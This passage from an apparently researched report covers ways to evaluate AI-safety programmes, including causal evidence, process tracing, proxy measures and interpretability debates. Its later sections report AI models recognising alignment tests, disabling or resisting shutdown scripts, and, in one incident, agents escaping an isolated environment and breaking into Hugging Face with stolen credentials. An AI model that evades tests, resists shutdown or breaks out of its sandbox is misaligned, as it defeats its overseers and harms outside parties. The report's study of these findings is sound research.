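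Ryan Kidd of MATS raised other difficulties in reply to Thomas-Walters. The programme aims both to bring new people into the field and to get others into it sooner, and its most important results usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also opposed choosing fellows at random from the best applicants, because the mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. Comparing past applicants would avoid that problem, since it would not change who gets in.

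A harder problem is that a few participants may account for most of a programme's effect. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says the company almost certainly would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that one outcome could matter more than dozens of ordinary jobs, and comparing applicants near the cut-off would probably miss it. Thomas-Walters answers that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The founders of Timaeus, another research organisation, told MATS that something like their research would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

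### A model of what field-building is worth

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models of the cost-effectiveness of programmes to expand the field. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers a prize competition, a social event and a workshop. It measures benefit in *quality-adjusted research years*, which give more weight to a year of work by a more able or productive researcher. The programmes compared favourably with funding research directly, though the results are tentative.

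Such a result needs numbers for the same steps that the training programmes have not measured, including how many people enter research because of the programme and how good they are at it. The companion model, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, reports that its builders supplied most of the assumptions second-hand after "a short moment of thought". They then adjusted the assumptions to fit together and to reflect differences of opinion between their staff and outside practitioners. They had not discussed the figures for one programme, the Atlas Fellowship, with its main organisers.

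Publishing the code at least let other people check the assumptions. One commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked about an apparent tenfold difference between researchers, because every ability setting they could find in the code was equal to one. A tenfold change in ability would change the estimated benefit about tenfold. The unit also measures only the research itself, so a year spent on a paper that no advocate, regulator or company ever uses can count as much as a year spent on one that changes a developer's decision.

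## What counts as evidence for a causal step

Every causal step contains three claims: one event took place, another came after it, and the first was a cause of the second (Mahoney, 2012, *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*). In step 4 of the audit example, the claims are that the developer accepted a finding, that it then delayed the release or changed the safeguards, and that it did so because of the finding. Each claim needs its own evidence. An email from the safety team might prove the first and a new launch date the second, but the third could still be false, since the developer might have moved the launch because the servers weren't ready.

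Many progress reports cover only the first claim. Suppose an audit group reports 12 papers, 40 meetings with developers and 9,000 downloads. These outputs don't show that any developer changed a decision, let alone that the group was the reason. A download doesn't even show that anyone read the paper. Counts like these are still useful for spotting a failure, because meetings that no developer attended can't have persuaded one.

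### Correlation and cause

Evidence that two events often occur together is also weaker than it looks. Suppose auditors have records of 60 findings, and developers accepted 30 of them.

| | Releases delayed after the developer accepted the finding | Releases delayed after the developer rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 20 of 25 | 4 of 5 |
| Careless developers | 1 of 5 | 5 of 25 |
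| All developers | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Careful developers delayed 80 percent of the time and careless ones 20 percent, whether or not they accepted the finding. Accepting a finding appears to more than double the chance of a delay in the bottom row because carefulness is a *confounder*, something that affects both events and so makes them go together even if neither causes the other.

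The 70 percent is still a good forecast of what a developer will do after accepting a finding, which is all that the plausibility of step 4 requires. But it is a poor measure of what the audit achieved, because in this example the same releases would have been late anyway. Correcting for that in step 5 requires evidence about causes.

Evaluators can compare similar cases, as in the first two rows, but they can only account for confounders they have thought of and can measure. Random assignment also deals with the confounders they have missed or can't measure. If a coin toss decides who receives an intervention, both groups should contain similar numbers of careful and careless people. Evaluators can't randomly assign whether a developer accepts a finding, but auditors could randomly vary how they present one.

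### A trial that measured almost every step

*Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of the immunisation programme that Charity Entrepreneurship uses as its model of a measurable map. The trial covered 134 villages in a poor part of Rajasthan. At the start, fewer than 2 percent of children aged one to three had received all the standard vaccines. The vaccines were free, but a full course took at least five visits, and on a typical working day 45 percent of the nurses responsible were absent. Parents might have come if the service had been reliable, or they might also have needed a reason to make the effort.

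A random draw divided the villages into three groups. Seva Mandir, a local charity, held a vaccination camp on a fixed date every month in 30 of them. In another 30, it held the same camps and also gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each vaccination and a set of metal plates when a child finished the course. (Charity Entrepreneurship describes the incentives as cash.) The remaining 74 villages got nothing new.

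Seva Mandir required timed and dated photographs of the nurses in the villages, and its records show that 1,269 of the 1,336 planned camps took place, so a disappointing result could not have been due to missing nurses. About 18 months after the camps began, interviewers who did not know which group a village was in asked mothers about every injection their children had received. They also checked the mothers' memories by looking for the scar that the tuberculosis vaccine leaves.

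In the villages with no camp, 6 percent of the children had received every vaccine. The table gives the results for the other two groups.

| | Reliable camp | Reliable camp with incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Children who had at least one injection | 78% | 74% |
| Share of those children who finished the course | 23% | 52% |
| All children who finished the course | 18% | 39% |

The third row is the product of the first two, apart from rounding. The incentives made no difference to whether families started but more than doubled the share who finished. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that most parents had no strong objection to vaccines but were putting off a slightly tiresome errand, and that the lentils gave them a small reward for doing it. The final rates alone would have been equally consistent with the lentils winning over parents who feared vaccines. Nobody measured procrastination directly,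 so it is still an inference.

The random draw also makes the comparison in the third row more reliable than the one in the second. It made the villages comparable, but not necessarily the families who turned up for a first injection. If the lentils had attracted many reluctant families, the two groups in the second row would contain different kinds of people. That is probably not a serious problem here, because about the same share of children in both groups got a first injection.

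The trial did not measure disease or deaths. For that last step, the programme relies on medical research showing that the vaccines protect children. It is safe to assume this protection for a child who has had the vaccines, but less safe to assume it for the child's neighbours, because 39 percent is too low for *herd immunity*, the point at which so many people are immune that a disease can't spread.

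Another charity might also get different results with the same lentils, because Seva Mandir had worked in the area for more than 50 years and villagers trusted it. Banerjee and colleagues could not test how well incentives work without reliable camps, so the trial is no evidence that handing out lentils would help where the nurse is often absent.

### Tracing the cause of one decision

Auditors of AI models can't copy this design, because only a handful of companies build the most powerful models. If a coin toss assigned two companies to each group, the groups could easily differ by chance in how careful the companies were. *Process tracing* is an alternative that needs only one case. An investigator looks for evidence within that case about which events caused which.

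The method relies on four kinds of test. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, credits them to Stephen Van Evera's 1997 work. The examples in the table concern the claim that an audit caused a company to delay a release by six weeks.

| Test | If the evidence is there | If it is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim is a little more likely | The claim is a little less likely | A manager praised the auditors at a conference |
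| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim is false | The managers knew of the finding before they chose the delay |
| Smoking gun | The claim is true | The claim may still be true | Private minutes record that the managers moved the date because of the finding |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is true and its rivals are false | The claim is false | A complete and reliable log of reasons for every change of date names only the audit |

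Real evidence is rarely this clear-cut. Minutes can be incomplete, and managers can give a respectable reason instead of the true one. Mahoney points out that every test depends on a general belief, such as "managers don't invent reasons in private minutes", and that the conclusion can be wrong if that belief is false.

He also argues that passing a hoop test is stronger evidence when few cases would pass it. His example is Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's claim that women had unusually high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should have been likely to be literate and live long lives. They were, and because that was rare in India, this was good evidence for the claim. In the audit example, knowing of the finding before the delay is an easy hoop, since software is often late for other reasons. A harder hoop is that engineers spent the six weeks working on the flaw the auditors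 had found.

Investigators can protect a favourite explanation by adjusting it each time a test goes badly. Suppose the company's calendar shows that managers chose the delay a day before the report arrived. A supporter of the audit might reply that someone had phoned them with the result. That could be true, but it is a new claim and needs a new test, such as looking for a record of the call. TASO's guide recommends such tests to guard against "just so" stories, and says that the bigger the change to the explanation, the more it needs fresh tests.

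Disproving one explanation doesn't always strengthen another. The *2019 Addendum* (2019) to an article on process tracing describes work by Zaks on how rival explanations relate, and notes that some can be true together. For example, the company might have been short of servers and also worried by the audit.

### How far one document should change a belief

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.6 chance that an audit caused a delay. She then obtains minutes that record the audit's finding as the reason, and judges that such minutes are eight times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Her probability that the audit caused the delay should rise to about 0.92.

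The evaluator's estimate of 0.6 implies that the audit caused the delay in 60 of 100 cases like this one. If minutes of this kind turn up in 80 percent of those 60 cases and 10 percent of the other 40, they turn up in 48 and 4 cases respectively. The audit then caused the delay in 48 of the 52 cases with such minutes, or 92 percent, so the evaluator should raise her estimate to 0.92.

A shorter calculation uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

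odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13, or 0.92.

The ratio of eight is a judgement, and the estimate depends on it. If the company likes to look responsible and often gives safety as the reason for a delay, the ratio might be two, and the estimate would rise only to 0.75. A press release praising the audit might deserve a ratio close to one, because the company would publish it either way. An email summarising the minutes would add almost nothing to them, so the evaluator shouldn't multiply by eight again.

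Failing to find the minutes is also evidence. With the figures above, they are missing in 12 of the 60 cases in which the audit caused the delay and in 36 of the other 40, so a thorough search that finds nothing should lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.25. If outsiders rarely get to see minutes, and the two percentages are 8 and 1 instead of 80 and 10, finding them would still raise the estimate to 0.92, but not finding them would lower it only to 0.58. An evaluator should write down both percentages before she looks, because afterwards she may be tempted to decide that the missing document was never likely to turn up.

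### Why this says less about the next audit

The 0.92 is the probability that one past delay had a particular cause. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next audit needs to know how often developers act on findings, and this case is one example. If developers had acted on 20 of 40 earlier findings, adding this case would raise the rate only from 50 to 51 percent, even if the cause of the delay were certain.

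The next company may also lack a support factor behind the last delay, such as a manager with the power to stop a launch. People usually trace delays that already look like successes, so a collection of these cases would probably exaggerate the success rate, as the published nudge trials did. The case is more useful for learning how an audit can work. If the minutes show that the finding mattered because it reached the chief engineer early, the auditors can try to reach the chief engineer early next time.

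### Contribution analysis

Process tracing is best suited to one causal step at a time. The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for judging a whole programme when several things influenced its results. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) recommends the method when an experiment is not practical. Evaluators using it check the programme's theory of change against the evidence and look at what else could have affected the outcome.

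Mayne divided contribution analysis into six steps. The evaluator states the causal question, draws the theory of change, and gathers existing evidence. She then writes an account of what the programme contributed and looks for its weak points, collects more evidence on those, and revises the account. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* advises treating these steps as a cycle, in which the last step leads back to the theory of change and the written account.

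For the six-week delay, the evaluator might find two other possible causes, a shortage of servers and a warning from a regulator. Suppose the servers arrived after two weeks, and the regulator's letter was about privacy and led to no extra work. Engineers spent the other four weeks building a filter against the misuse that the auditors had demonstrated. The evaluator could fairly conclude that the audit probably accounts for about four of the six weeks, which is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the audit caused the delay.

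MandE News' *Making causal claims* quotes a warning from Michael Patton, another evaluator, that people who value this method may always find some link between their work and the result they wanted. On this view, the standard is so weak that evaluators are extremely unlikely to find no contribution. They can make the method stricter by saying in advance what would lead them to conclude there was none. For the audit, that might be that the managers had fixed the new date before they knew the auditors' result, or that nobody worked on the flaw during the delay.

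### Marking the evidence on the map

Once evaluators have gathered evidence for the arrows, they can mark its strength on the map. A plan to restore oyster reefs in the Gulf of Mexico provides a good model. Restored reefs might break up waves, slowing shore erosion and so protecting roads and buildings. *Evidence Library for Oyster Reef Restoration in the Gulf of Mexico*, by Warnell, Karasik and colleagues, has a separate entry for each arrow and grades its evidence as high, moderate, fair, low or none. The grade depends on how many types of evidence there are, whether the results agree, how sound the methods are and how well the findings apply to the Gulf. Each entry also lists outside factors that could change the result. According to the Nicholas Institute's *Use Case*, the map's arrows are coloured by grade to make the gaps easy to see.

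Warnell and colleagues graded the evidence that reefs make waves smaller as low. Laboratory tests found an effect, but with waves only 10 to 13 centimetres high, and there were few field studies. They graded the evidence for the next step, from smaller waves to less erosion, as moderate. They also graded the two steps together, using studies that measured the shoreline behind a reef but not why it changed. That evidence was moderate too, although the results were mixed. In Mobile Bay, Alabama, for example, one pair of reefs reduced shoreline retreat by more than 40 percent and another made no difference. A single grade for the whole chain would have hidden that people know more about whether reefs protect the shore than about how they do it.

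A graded claim can still be wrong about cause. The library gives a high grade to the claim that restoring reefs promotes scientific research, because scientists have published many studies of restoration. Those studies could not exist without restored reefs, but without the reefs the scientists might have published just as many studies on something else.

A map needs these grades as well as the plausibility estimates, because strong evidence can show that a step usually fails. The example below shows how an audit group might mark its map, using the earlier estimates and evidence invented for illustration.

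| Causal step | Plausibility | Evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access in time | 0.8 | High | Dated records from 30 earlier audits at several companies |
| 2. Detection | 0.5 | Fair | Trials on models with flaws that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than real ones |
| 3. Acceptance | 0.6 | Moderate | Written replies from developers, some of them vague |
| 4. Delay or new safeguards | 0.5 | Low | One delay traced in detail |
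| 5. Harm prevented | 0.3 | None | Nobody has observed what would have happened otherwise |

Steps 2 and 4 have the same plausibility, but a few good studies would probably change the estimate more for step 4. The grades therefore also help in choosing what to test first.

Marking arrows one at a time can hide an assumption that several of them share. Charity Entrepreneurship, for example, relies on funders to judge charities well. If funders are poor judges, a new charity's first grant, second grant and growing budget are all misleading, though they may look like separate signs of success. A map should show such an assumption once, with lines to every arrow that depends on it.

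### When well-supported steps do not join up

Good evidence that A leads to B, and that B leads to C, does not guarantee that A leads to C. One reason is that researchers may have observed the two steps in different places. On the Gulf coast, restoring reefs is meant to protect buildings by slowing the erosion that damages them, but Warnell and colleagues warn that the most threatened buildings may not be where people can restore reefs. Most restoration projects are in sheltered estuaries, while much of the spending on replacing lost sand seems to go to exposed ocean beaches. Reefs are also hard to restore in rough water, where breaking up the waves would help most.

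Another reason is that A may produce a kind of B that doesn't lead to C. An audit might lead a company to add a filter that blocks only the auditors' own examples. Studies may have shown that filters prevent harm, but those filters blocked a much wider range of requests.

The two steps can also work for different developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that auditing 100 models leads developers to add a filter to 40 of them, and that a filter would prevent serious harm from 30 of the 100. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.3 suggests that audits prevent serious harm from 12 models. But the 40 models may all come from cautious companies that sell only to customers they have checked, and the 30 dangerous ones from other developers. The audits would then prevent no serious harm. The product rule still holds, but the second factor must be the chance that a filter prevents serious harm given that an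 audit led to it, which here is zero.

In medicine, a treatment's effect on an intermediate step can be a poor guide to its effect on the final outcome, even when the step predicts how individual patients fare. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and in some of them the drugs leave no detectable tumour. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with no detectable tumour after treatment had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest. But differences in how well treatments cleared tumours explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how well they prevented these events.

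Buyse and colleagues suggest several explanations. Patients with less dangerous cancers may do better on both measures whatever drug they take, which would make the disappearance of the tumour more a sign of a good outlook than a cause of it. A drug may also do harm in some other way. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have a tumour, which would narrow the gap between a good first drug and a poor one. Because there were only 12 trials, of very different treatments, the true figure could be as high as 25 percent, but even that would be a weak basis for prediction.

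The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for deciding whether to trust a chain like this, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out for medical research. For audits and filters, they become:

1. Could the audit increase harm by some route other than the filter, for example by giving customers false confidence?
2. Could a confounder explain why models with filters cause less harm?
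3. Could audits change the behaviour of different developers from the ones whose filters would prevent harm?

If the answer to each question is "probably not", multiplying the estimates for the steps is reasonably safe. Otherwise, the best remedy is evidence that follows the same cases through several steps. The Rajasthan researchers had this evidence because they could compare villages from the opening of a camp to the last injection. Auditors could get some of it by retesting each model after the developer has added a filter, using attacks that were not in their report.

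## When an intermediate result stands in for the final goal

AI safety researchers can seldom check whether their work achieves its final goal, and much of it is meant for models that nobody has built yet. They therefore judge progress by *stand-in measures*, which are intermediate results they can observe, such as how often a lie detector catches today's models lying.

A stand-in measure is good if success on it should raise people's confidence that the real goal is nearer. If a team would be just as likely to score high whether or not the goal was nearer, the likelihood ratio is one and the score is no evidence of progress, however precisely the team measures it.

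### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Medicine has a famous case of a stand-in measure that failed. People who often have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so from the late 1960s hospitals watched for these beats and treated them. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, they did so for two decades without evidence that it helped. The theory of change had two steps: a drug suppresses the extra beats, and fewer extra beats mean fewer deaths. Doctors could check the first step with a heart monitor, but they assumed the second.

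The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the second step. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave them one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 of them (75 percent), and only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned each of them a drug or a placebo.

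Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the three drugs, encainide or flecainide, died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). This was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving the two drugs and continued the trial with the third. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

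The trial tested the theory under favorable conditions, because it admitted only patients in whom a drug had already achieved the intermediate result of fewer extra heartbeats. Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also caused dangerous heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats did not reveal. Drug companies' earlier records of more than 3,000 patients had not revealed the problem either, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990). Some heart attack survivors die whatever their treatment, so without a placebo group it is easy to blame the disease for deaths the drug caused.

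*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since applied this result too broadly, to patients with heart conditions the trial did not study.

### From a theory of change to a task for today

The heart trial could settle the question because doctors could count deaths. AI safety researchers must choose their stand-in measures without such a count, and one well-known team has described how it chooses its own.

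Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, studies what happens inside AI models. It used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, a full account of how a network turns inputs into outputs. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this aim. It was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and wanted research that would be useful within about ten years.

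The team's projects now often start from a theory of change. The team picks one problem on the way to its goal and calls that problem the *North Star*. Because the North Star usually concerns future models, the team then looks for a *proxy task*, a stand-in it can try on current ones. The table paraphrases three of the team's examples.

| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
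| People can find out how well aligned future models are | Future models behave the same whether or not they are in a test | Suppress test recognition in a current model and see whether its behaviour changes |
| People catch an AI that is scheming against them | Researchers can identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Train a model to have a hidden goal, and ask researchers who don't know the goal to find it |
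| Developers control more precisely what a model learns | Developers can stop a model relying on a misleading clue that they can't remove from the data | Put the clue in every training example, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

For each proxy task, the team asks whether success would convince it that it had moved towards the North Star. It has doubts about some of its own examples. In the best-known experiment with a hidden goal, the researchers had a set of documents that included obviously suspicious ones from the model's training. Some researchers solved the task with what amounted to a clever text search, which might not work on a model that was really scheming.

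### Better reconstruction, disappointing results

The team's main example of a poor stand-in comes from its own work on *sparse autoencoders*. A language model's internal activity at one point is a long list of numbers, and each number can play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to split this activity into readable parts. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called *features*, and rebuilds each list by adding together a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept, such as legal language. The usual score measures how closely the rebuilt list resembles the original for a given number of features.

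The team spent much of 2024 on this method, and new designs improved its reconstruction score. But the team could not achieve perfect reconstruction, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admits that he learned little in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would handle data unlike its training data better than an ordinary detector would, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget something. Sparse autoencoders did help reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model knows anything about a particular person, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.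 The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders less priority. It still considered them useful, but not enough to justify how much work the field was putting into them.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the team's distrust of the reconstruction score and explains one reason for it. The score depends on the size of the errors, not on whether useful information survives. A small part of the activity may carry the information that matters, and losing it would barely affect the score.

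*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features, so someone using them to look for a rare sign of deception could miss it.

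*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes a similar check on medical scans. The sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activity of an untrained network with random weights about as well as that of two trained networks. But the features from the random network scored at most 0.65 at recognising anatomy, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The trained networks' full activity scored about 0.91, and the best sparse autoencoders kept at least 90 percent of that performance.

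Korznikov and colleagues also warn that scores on practical tasks can mislead. They trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the parts at or near random values. These constrained versions scored 0.69 at detecting concepts, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 at making targeted changes to the model, compared with 0.72. A good score on such a task therefore doesn't show that a method has found the model's real features, and it may not even show that the full method was necessary. The DeepMind team's rule is to try the simplest methods first and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

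### A perfect score from a model that recognised the test

Developers often test a model's alignment by giving it a made-up situation in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. In one such test of 100 situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11 percent of the time. But Sonnet 4.5 also said in more than 80 percent of its answers that it seemed to be in a test.

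The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model, describes how researchers identified patterns of internal activity connected with recognising a test and weakened them. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to 8 or 9 percent at most. Weakening ten features chosen at random produced no misbehaviour, so the increase probably did not come just from disturbing the model.

The evidence does not fully support the DeepMind team's conclusion that the test had been measuring the model's ability to recognise tests instead of its alignment. In a test of research sabotage, the same treatment raised misbehaviour from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40 percent. In a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement and that the model had also become better behaved.

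The 8 percent figure is the highest of 14 results, most of which were 5 percent or lower. The researchers had also adjusted the strength of the treatment to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use either.

The case does show how much weaker a test score can become as evidence once a model can recognise the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model always scores zero for misbehaviour. If an unsafe model scores zero only 10 percent of the time, a score of zero raises the auditor's confidence that the model is safe from 50 to 91 percent. If an unsafe model usually recognises the test and scores zero 80 percent of the time, the same score raises that confidence only to 56 percent. In the five-step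 audit, this would weaken step 2, detection, without visibly changing the auditors' results.

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model deceived rarely partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it no longer trusted them to represent real situations, according to a passage from its report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

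### When the measure becomes the target

A common objection to the DeepMind approach is based on *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review of the team's article, supports the new approach but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it is likely to diverge from the North Star.

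A method's score can overstate its merit even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team compares many methods, and half of the variation in their scores comes from real merit and half from quirks of the task. About half of the winner's lead will then typically come from the quirks. A team that keeps adjusting one method to raise its score may do worse, because it can end up with tricks that work only on that task. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that learns to spot open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people strategically.

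The team responds to this problem by testing its own proxy tasks. It keeps looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, tries its methods on different data, and replaces any task that no longer tracks the North Star. It also helps to have one result that researchers measure but don't try to change directly. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers could safely work on suppressing test recognition. If they had worked on raising the rate of misbehaviour, they might just have found a way to make the model behave badly.

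These precautions depend on people noticing the gap. The investigators in the heart trial noticed it because they counted deaths as well as extra beats. For a North Star that concerns future models, the nearest equivalent is to try old methods on each new model, which at least shows whether their success carries over.

### Whether the approach gives up on understanding

Other critics object to the goal itself. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, still wants to understand neural networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares the practical approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will fail, and future AI may be very different from today's.

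Gao agrees that researchers need feedback but thinks that work on understanding models can provide its own. For example, researchers can remove everything from a model except the small part that supposedly explains a behaviour, and see whether the behaviour still occurs. In 2022 an explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen of a model's components, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team used small models that it had trained to be easy to interpret, and Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures.

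In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh makes a different complaint about researchers who study a model's internal activity but judge their work by practical results. They do the extra work of looking inside the model, then have to compete with easier methods that don't. The projects that survive are the ones that outperform these methods, and those may not be the projects that taught anyone how the model works.

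The DeepMind team has given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making advanced AI safe, and it doubts that safety requires complete reverse-engineering. It also argues that a proxy task can test understanding. In its example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. If so, a clearer prompt should solve the problem. When the team added a statement that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

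That was a fair test of the explanation for Gemini, but the explanation did not hold for every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Gao would probably see this as a reason to seek deeper understanding, though nobody has yet shown that a fuller account of Gemini's internal workings would have predicted the Codex models' behavior.

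Researchers have not settled the argument. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research directions, and lists as an open problem how faithfully proxy tasks reflect the real goal.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

The most radical objection is to starting from a theory of change at all. In a comment under the DeepMind article, a researcher whom other commenters call Richard argues that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" for the most important breakthroughs in advance. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had thought of those theories, while considering only plans that would work within ten years. McLean heard a similar argument in the interviews about basic research.

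David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, uses Galileo as his example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Venetian glassmakers had learned to make spectacle lenses, and the city's senators valued the telescope because it showed distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point one at the sky, but he did, and he discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected to the first version of the essay because Galileo had been working on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and changed the text. So Galileo had a question in mind, but no plan for using the answer.

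These examples also leave out the failures. People remember Newton's mechanics, but he also spent years on alchemy. A list of great discoveries can't show how often curiosity leads to one. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers.

The DeepMind team accepts that the objection might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do. The team wants some, but expects too many researchers to choose it anyway because they enjoy it. The team therefore thinks the next researcher to change direction should usually move towards practical work.

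Its compromise is to explore with a time limit. Researchers choose a promising setting, such as how a model reasons through a hard problem, and follow their curiosity for about two weeks. They then look for a task that shows whether they have found something real. If they can't find one, they normally move on, although they can extend the time once and should allow longer in areas where results come slowly.

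Whether such a limit helps depends on how soon good ideas look promising. Suppose that one idea in ten is good, that every idea takes 12 weeks to pursue fully, and that bad ideas never look promising. A team that pursues every idea fully has one success every 120 weeks on average. If it drops any idea that doesn't look promising after two weeks, and half of the good ideas do by then, it averages one success every 50 weeks. The limit makes successes less frequent if fewer than about 18 percent of good ideas look promising within two weeks. It could also do harm if the few great discoveries take longer to look promising, since one of those may be worth more than all the quick successes together.

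The DeepMind article includes a possible example of a project that was slow to reach a practical question. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, supervised a project that began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. This gave them their first practical question, which was whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to jailbreak. The project might have failed if they had started by looking for a proxy task. The DeepMind team attributes the success of Lindsey's group to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that many other researchers can count on either.

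## What is known about the steps from safety tests and policy proposals to changed conduct

AI companies have let outsiders test their models for several years, and California has turned a much-debated safety proposal into law. By December 2026, people could therefore compare their theories of change for both testing and policy with a record of what had happened. That record is much fuller for the early steps than for the later ones.

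### Access to the models

The first step in the audit map is for outsiders to get timely access to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Companies that allowed more access usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing and scope of the assessments and what the assessors published.

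Outside evaluators also had little time with models before release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies for the longest unbroken period that an outside evaluator had spent testing a model before its release. One company answered three to five weeks, and another answered two to three. Typical periods were probably shorter.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, test their models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). A month later, an executive order invited but did not require companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation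 framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government would share its method for vetting models only with a select group of companies, so others cannot judge what passing means.

An incident in July 2026 showed that a test just before release can come too late. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, when its AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). To prevent such harm, auditors need access while the company is still training a model and using it internally.

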